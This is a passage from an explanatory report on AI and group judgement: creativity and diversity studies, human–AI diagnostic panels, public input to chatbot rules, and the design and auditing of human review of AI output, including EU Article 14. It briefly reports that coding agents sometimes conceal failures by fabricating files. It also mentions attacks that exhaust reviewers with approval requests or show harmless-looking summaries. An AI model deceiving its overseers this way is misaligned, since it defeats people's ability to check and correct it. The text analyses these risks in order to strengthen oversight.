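*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than that of people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). The size of the diversity effect is uncertain because the estimate comes from only six comparisons. Still, the result fits the arithmetic above, in which a tool can improve each person's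 work while reducing what the group adds.

AI systems' own ideas show the same pattern. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared students' ideas for new products with ideas from GPT-4. The AI's ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth by customers' intention to buy, but they were more alike. The researchers also reanalysed data from earlier studies and found the same loss of diversity in all of them, with effects from 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. Using newer models, giving the model randomly chosen personas, and pooling ideas from several companies' models each made the ideas more varied. With 1,000 AI ideas instead of 100, coverage came close to that of the human ideas, though the AI still had trouble reaching some areas that people had explored.

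The stage at which people use AI also seems to matter. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people with different first languages wrote metaphors with AI assistance. Their metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied the ideas, but most of the variety remained when people had the ideas and the AI only helped express them. The testers looking for ways to misuse a model could therefore write down their own ideas before asking an AI to develop them.

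Some studies of judgement have found no such effect, or the opposite. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the forecasting errors of three AI models correlated at 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT was released, the human crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but no more than their shared movement towards the truth would explain (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from just before the release with forecasts from about three months later, so it is weak evidence about people who have now used AI for years.

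The more interesting exception is *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis. People who had AI help on the first 15 cases and then worked alone made fewer errors in common on the next 15 than people who had worked without AI throughout (scores of 18.4 against 31.9). They had become more accurate, so they had fewer errors to share, but their remaining errors were also more varied. This is probably because they learned from the AI while they had it and couldn't copy it afterwards. If so, a company could use an AI to train its raters and then collect their verdicts without it.

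### Groups that include AI systems

An AI can also join a group as a member instead of advising the people in it. The best evidence comes from medicine, because researchers had already studied how to pool doctors' diagnoses. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that groups as small as two were more accurate than individual doctors, and that accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists were also more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field.

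Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, added AI models to such groups. They used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors, and asked five language models for their own lists. Doctors and models phrase the same disease in many ways, so software first matched each answer to a standard medical vocabulary. The lists were then combined as follows:

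1. Each diagnosis scores 1 divided by its rank, so the top diagnosis on a list scores 1, the next ½ and the next ⅓. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* had tested this rule on groups of people.
2. The score is multiplied by a weight for whoever made the list. Every weight starts at 1. For each practice case that a member gets right, its weight rises by the share of the group that got the case wrong, so the rule rewards members who are right when others aren't. Each model has its own weight, while the doctors share one, because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.
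3. The scores for each diagnosis are added up, and the highest total goes to the top of the group's list.

In an invented example, three diagnosticians each list two possible diagnoses for a patient. Each doctor has a weight of 1, and the model has a weight of 1.4.

| Diagnosis | Doctor A | Doctor B | Model | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
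| Heart attack | – | – | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pneumonia | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| Inflammation around the heart | 1 | – | – | 1 |

The clot wins although nobody ranked it first, because all three considered it and each had a different favourite. The method suits medicine well because there are tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones agree. On a yes-or-no question, by contrast, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

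Groups that mixed doctors and AI models beat individual doctors, individual models, groups of only doctors and groups of only models. Adding even one doctor improved every model, although four of the five models were better than the average doctor. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual doctor had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. So a single doctor could supply the diagnosis a model had missed in at least a tenth of all cases. The models also agreed with each other more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong.

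All five models date from early 2024 or earlier, and doctors would add less to a current model. An editorial board also chose the cases partly for their teaching value, so Zöller and colleagues treat the improvement as an upper limit on what to expect in a clinic.

Collecting many opinions on every case is expensive. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a cheaper method in *Beyond AI advice*. One person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person decides only if the two disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but needs the second person in only 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. In simulations using more than 41,000 existing judgements on tasks such as spotting skin cancer and fake videos, the method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

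The method does better than giving people the AI's advice because people tend to stick to their own answers. When someone disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas a second person judging independently agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who disagreed with it kept their own right answer 80% of the time after seeing its advice, while the second person agreed with that answer only 47% of the time. On the cases the AI got wrong, the method was therefore about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving advice. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right on 77% of cases. An overseer who mainly wants to catch an AI's dangerous mistakes might reasonably prefer giving advice, even though it is less accurate overall. The method also did badly at detecting fake hotel reviews in some comparisons where the AI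 explained its advice, because people's own judgements of the reviews were barely better than chance.

### Judgements about values

People disagree about whether a chatbot should help to write a political attack advert. Pooling their views can show which rules they could accept, and give those affected some say in them. Averaging the views doesn't bring anyone closer to a correct answer, because the disagreement isn't random error around one, and no later event or expert panel will show who was right.

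In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's but can't reply. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software then grouped participants who tended to vote alike, and found two groups.

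The organisers wanted statements that both groups supported. One way to measure this is to multiply the share who agree in each group. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300:

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement X | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.19 |
| Statement Y | 70% | 65% | 68.5% | 0.46 |

X wins an ordinary vote, but Y wins on the product because the small group's opposition counts heavily against X. Community Notes, on the social network formerly called Twitter, works on a similar principle.

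The organisers merged similar statements, rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers, and used them to train a small model. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from several countries and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. In both cases the company decided what to do with the answers.

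AI can also help people write a statement that they all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described such a system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion. It works in small groups:

1. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
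2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks a winner.
4. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The system drafts and selects a revised statement, and the members vote on it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, paid extra for doing well, so a professional might have done better than the AI. Groups were less divided after the process, as they were in a later trial in the same project with a representative sample of about 200 people in Britain. However, group members never spoke to each other, and the system didn't check whether their claims were true, so a group could unite behind a statement based on a false belief.

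### Objections to public input

The result depends on who takes part. A thousand Americans can't represent a chatbot's users in India or Brazil. A sample may also provide less information than its size suggests if some of its members think alike. Survey researchers use the effective-number formula to account for this when they sample from clusters, such as neighbourhoods. If 1,000 people come from 50 towns, with 20 in each, and answers within a town correlate at 0.05, the sample provides about as much information as 510 independent people.

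Using AI to run a consultation can also change who takes part. In a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less willing to join a public discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and that the difference depended on their attitudes to AI. An AI-run consultation about AI could therefore leave out many of the people who trust it least. Others may take part but let a chatbot write their contribution. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which language models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed, so the public could appear more united than it is.

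The people who frame a question influence the answers. The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI wrote the opening statements, removed some that people submitted and reworded the rest. They asked how a chatbot should behave, but not whether a company should build it or who should profit from it. Publishing every submission, with the reason for each change, would make the organisers' influence easier to check, but it wouldn't let participants ask a different question.

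A search for agreement can also give too little weight to minorities' objections. Multiplying the shares protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose 3% of participants use screen readers but vote like everyone else on most matters. The software would probably place them in one of the larger groups, where their objection to a particular rule would barely change the score. People in small minorities may therefore need a separate consultation, or rights that no vote can remove.

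Pooling can also hide larger disagreements. If half of the public wants a chatbot to put individual freedom first and half wants it to put the common good first, neither principle will pass a test of broad agreement. The model still has to do something when the two conflict, so the company's own training will settle the question, and nobody will be told that the public was divided. The company could instead publish the split and let users choose, at least where the choice affects only them.

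The Habermas Machine gives dissenters more protection, because they can criticise a draft and vote against the revision. But if one model drafts statements for thousands of groups, any slant it has will appear in all the statements, and agreement between the groups will be weak evidence that the public shares their view. Giving some groups a different company's model, and others a human mediator, would help show how much of the agreement came from the model.

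## Making human review work in organisations and law

People's judgement of an AI's output only matters if someone can act on it. Many organisations appoint reviewers without giving them what they need to do the job. A loan officer, for example, may have the formal power to overrule an AI's recommendation, but see only the recommendation, have two minutes per case and have to justify every disagreement to a manager. The bank can truthfully say that a person makes the final decision, but the officer will nearly always accept the AI's recommendation.

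### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, a reviewer must have the relevant information, notice signs of a problem and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the reviewer needs permission, skill, willingness and a useful action available in time. An organisation therefore has to give reviewers independent information, time and the authority to stop the system, ensure that they are competent, and assure them that using this authority won't count against them.

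Independent information is evidence about what a system did that doesn't come from the system's own account. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of an indicator that showed only that the controls had signalled it to close. People who oversee AI agents can make a similar mistake. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers trusted a coding agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating files. They suggest checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions.

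Lack of time can make review worse without anyone deciding to lower the standard. A reviewer with six hours a day for 60 cases can spend six minutes on each. If AI triples the number of cases, she can spend only two.

Reviewers' competence depends on their training and practice, and on whom the organisation chooses. People using an AI agent can easily end up working outside their own field, as when an experienced developer has it write code in a programming language they don't know.

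Reviewers can lack authority even when they are free to say what they think. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students and commented on at least five conversations a week. Their comments led to only one change in the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before they affected students. The tutors found the work repetitive and disliked not knowing whether their comments made any difference.

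The researchers then redesigned the tutors' screen. Tutors liked choosing which conversations to review and sharing examples with each other, but they still doubted that their work mattered. The researchers concluded that an interface can't make up for a missing link between a reviewer's comments and the system's behaviour. Eight tutors is a small group, but reviewers elsewhere would have the same reason to lose interest if nothing happened when they objected.

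Penalties for stopping a system are often informal. A reviewer who delays a product launch may have to justify the delay, while nobody may ever trace a missed error back to the reviewer who let it through. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance add to the pressure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and ensuring that reviewers don't benefit when the AI's output passes.

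Adding a second reviewer won't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

A reviewer stops an error only if all five conditions hold. If each has an independent 90% chance of holding for any given error, the reviewer stops about 59% of errors (0.9⁵). If she dares to act on only 40% of the problems she finds, the figure falls to 26%, and better explanations from the AI would raise it only slightly.

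### Approval, monitoring and batch review

An organisation also has to decide when people should look at the AI's work.

| Mode | When the person acts | Works best for | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Before an action | A few actions that nobody can undo | People approve from habit |
| Monitoring with intervention | While the system runs | Actions that someone can stop in time | Attention fades when little goes wrong |
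| Batch review | After a unit of work | Large amounts of reversible work | Harm may happen before the review |

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that people can't approve every action of an agent that carries out long tasks. It recommends combining all three modes with AI-assisted oversight, and choosing the mode based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Singapore's own framework for AI agents asks organisations to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything outside the limits the user has set.

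Suppose an agent makes 400 changes a day to a company's customer database. Approving each one in 15 seconds would take 100 minutes, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. If only eight changes are irreversible, a reviewer could spend five minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes. The company could monitor the rest as they happen and review them together before they take effect.

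Batch review can also reveal problems that reviewers miss when they approve actions one at a time. An agent might export a list of customers, create a public folder and copy a file into it. Each action looks ordinary, but a reviewer who sees all three can tell that the agent is about to publish the list. This advantage is lost when a batch is very large, because reviewers don't read to the end.

Monitoring depends on a stop control that works. Bengio and colleagues say that developers should put this control outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with it, and should let people slow, pause or redirect an agent as well as shut it down. Someone also has to be able to reverse the agent's effects, because stopping an agent doesn't restore records it has already deleted.

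Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent, which could be a sensible use of their attention, but the finding doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments. Google DeepMind researchers also expect attacks that wear people down with approval requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

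The Singapore Consensus proposes that organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This works only if reviewers' decisions are sound evidence of reliability. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are wrong and reviewers catch a fifth of those. They reject 1% of actions, so the agent appears to be right 99% of the time. Less careful review would therefore make the agent appear ready for more freedom sooner.

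Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in a long plan that is already under way. The objection still has some merit, since much of the evidence of harm comes from short experiments and users' own reports. But in Anthropic's experiment, testers became less likely to stop planted dangerous commands as a session went on, so people don't seem to adapt within a few hours. The paper lists many remedies, including breaks, rotations and having people decide first, but doesn't test whether they work in combination.

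### A company that doubled its output

Software development provides some of the best data on reviewers' workload. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague usually reviews before the code joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

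The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Because more people were also contributing, the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, these figures imply roughly the following:

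| | Start | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

(The table assumes that the review shares and the volume figures start from the same period, so it is only approximate.)

Although the percentages fell, people commented on more pull requests than before. But the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

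Despite this, the share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes (the revert rate) declined slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A large increase in code that broke the product would probably have led to more reversals. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks.

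These rates say much less about the quality of review. The merge rate counts what reviewers let through, so it can stay high because the code is good or because they have become lenient. A revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and undo that change instead of patching it. Three invented companies with very different reviewers can have the same revert rate:

| Per 100 pull requests | Faulty | Faults caught in review | Faults merged | Merged faults later reverted |
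| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful review | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Weak review, and fewer faults noticed later | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Weak review, but better code | 6.25 | 1.25 | 5 | 1 |

The company's bug fixes also grew faster than its pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Security holes and hard-to-maintain code can take years to cause trouble, so they would hardly affect either rate.

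The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so it may not be typical. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in 224 organisations reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took 20% longer to get from first human review to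 a decision. Reviewers may therefore examine AI-written code more closely when they review it, while more of it reaches the product without human review.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, including many that employers use for hiring and schools use for grading. Most coding agents fall outside this category. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

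- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

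| What a reviewer needs | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent information | Means to monitor the system and interpret its output | Whether any evidence comes from outside the system |
| Time | "Support" from the deployer | How many cases one person may review |
| Competence | Suitable skills and training | How well reviewers must perform |
| Authority | The power to override and stop the system | Whether anyone ever uses it |
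| No penalty | No explicit rule | Whether targets punish people who object |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. In October 2026, therefore, Article 14 did not yet bind anyone, and nobody could know how strictly regulators would interpret "effectively".

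### Whether a mandate can do harm

In a 2021 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that such policies can make matters worse. He cites evidence that people can't do what the policies require, and says the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. For example, a welfare agency that wants to use an inaccurate fraud detector can answer its critics by promising that an official will check every accusation. This promise makes the detector easier to defend even if the official corrects few of its mistakes.

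The official may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where the control room gave the operators misleading information but public accounts emphasised their errors. The loan officer from the start of the section could be blamed in the same way for approving a ruinous loan in two minutes.

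The Act doesn't rely on human reviewers alone. It also sets rules on accuracy and risk management, and describes human oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after those rules are applied. A defender of Article 14 could argue that removing the requirement for oversight might leave affected people with nobody able to stop a harmful system. But the other safeguards may be weaker because people counted on the reviewer, so they may not make up for a reviewer who fails.

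A better reply is that a mandate can require evidence that review works. Green similarly proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show empirical support for the planned form of human oversight, and get public approval. If the fraud detector's reviewers caught few false accusations in a trial, the agency couldn't defend the detector by pointing to their presence. It would have to improve the review or the detector, or abandon the project.

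Evidence would also help with the problem Elish describes. If a trial showed that reviewers with two minutes per case miss most errors, the bank could hardly blame the loan officer for missing one. But a company that designs its own trial has a reason to choose easy test cases, so a regulator should have someone else choose them.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A planted-error audit puts deliberate mistakes in the normal queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for faster reviews, fewer rejections and fewer requests for information. These signs are harder to interpret than audit results, where the right answers are known in advance. A reviewer who speeds up may have become careless or more skilled, and she may reject less because the AI has improved.

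Suppose an insurer's AI drafts 10,000 answers a month to customers who ask what their policies cover, and staff review every draft. The insurer could test them as follows:

1. Someone outside the review team prepares 100 drafts with serious errors, based where possible on real failures.
2. Software spreads them randomly through a month's queue. It blocks any that a reviewer approves, so that no customer receives one.
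3. The auditor counts an error as caught only if the reviewer's action would have stopped the answer from going out. A worried note that nobody reads doesn't count.
4. An AI checker judges the same 100 drafts alone, and reviewers don't see its verdicts.
5. Specialists confirm that another 400 drafts are good, and the auditor counts how many of these the reviewers and the AI wrongly reject.

If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

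±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 100 errors and a catch rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Halving it takes 400 errors. If two months have 100 errors each, the margin on the change between them is about 14 points, so the insurer couldn't be confident that a fall from 60% to 50% was real.

Suppose the results are:

| | AI catches | AI misses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
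| Reviewers catch | 48 | 14 | 62 |
| Reviewers miss | 22 | 16 | 38 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The reviewers' true catch rate is probably between 52% and 72%. The AI caught eight more errors than the reviewers did, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time if the two were equally good. The 14 errors that only the reviewers caught matter more for deciding whether to keep human review. If the insurer blocks every draft that either the reviewers or the AI reject, it stops 84 of the 100 errors, compared with 70 for the AI alone.

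The catch rate isn't enough by itself, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. Suppose the reviewers wrongly reject 20 of the 400 good drafts (5%) and the AI rejects 8 (2%). If 2% of ordinary drafts contain a serious error, a month's work would turn out like this:

| Who can block a draft | Errors stopped, out of 200 | Good drafts rejected, out of 9,800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers only | 124 | 490 |
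| AI only | 140 | 196 |
| Either | 168 | 490 to 686 |

(The last figure depends on how often both reject the same good draft.)

Adding the reviewers to the AI therefore stops 28 more errors a month, but also causes 294 to 490 more good drafts to be wrongly rejected. At two minutes a draft, the reviewers spend about 333 hours a month, or about 12 hours for each extra error stopped. That may be worthwhile if a typical error is telling a cancer patient that her treatment isn't covered, but not if it is giving the wrong opening hours. Whether review is worthwhile also depends on the true number of extra errors stopped, which could be from about 14 to 42 given the margin of error.

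The result applies to real errors only if the planted ones resemble them. Reviewers may learn to recognise clumsy fakes, or look harder if errors suddenly become common. In this example, planting 100 errors raises the share of faulty drafts from 2% to about 3%, which reviewers are unlikely to notice. Putting all 100 in a queue of 500 would make errors far more common than usual, so the test would not measure how well reviewers catch them in normal work.

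Specialists should also recheck a random sample of approved drafts to look for unfamiliar kinds of error. About 0.8% of approved drafts would still contain a serious error, so a sample of 300 would include only two or three of them. That is too few to estimate a catch rate, but one might contain a new kind of mistake to include in the next audit.

If five reviewers each saw 20 of the planted errors, the margin of error on each person's score would be about 22 percentage points, so any ranking managers made from the scores could be mostly luck. Punishing people for low scores would also encourage them to reject anything doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

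If the reviewers had caught nothing the AI missed, the insurer would have had little reason to pay them to read every draft. It could have moved most of them to the cases customers dispute, where they could look at the policy and the customer's evidence themselves and overturn the answer.
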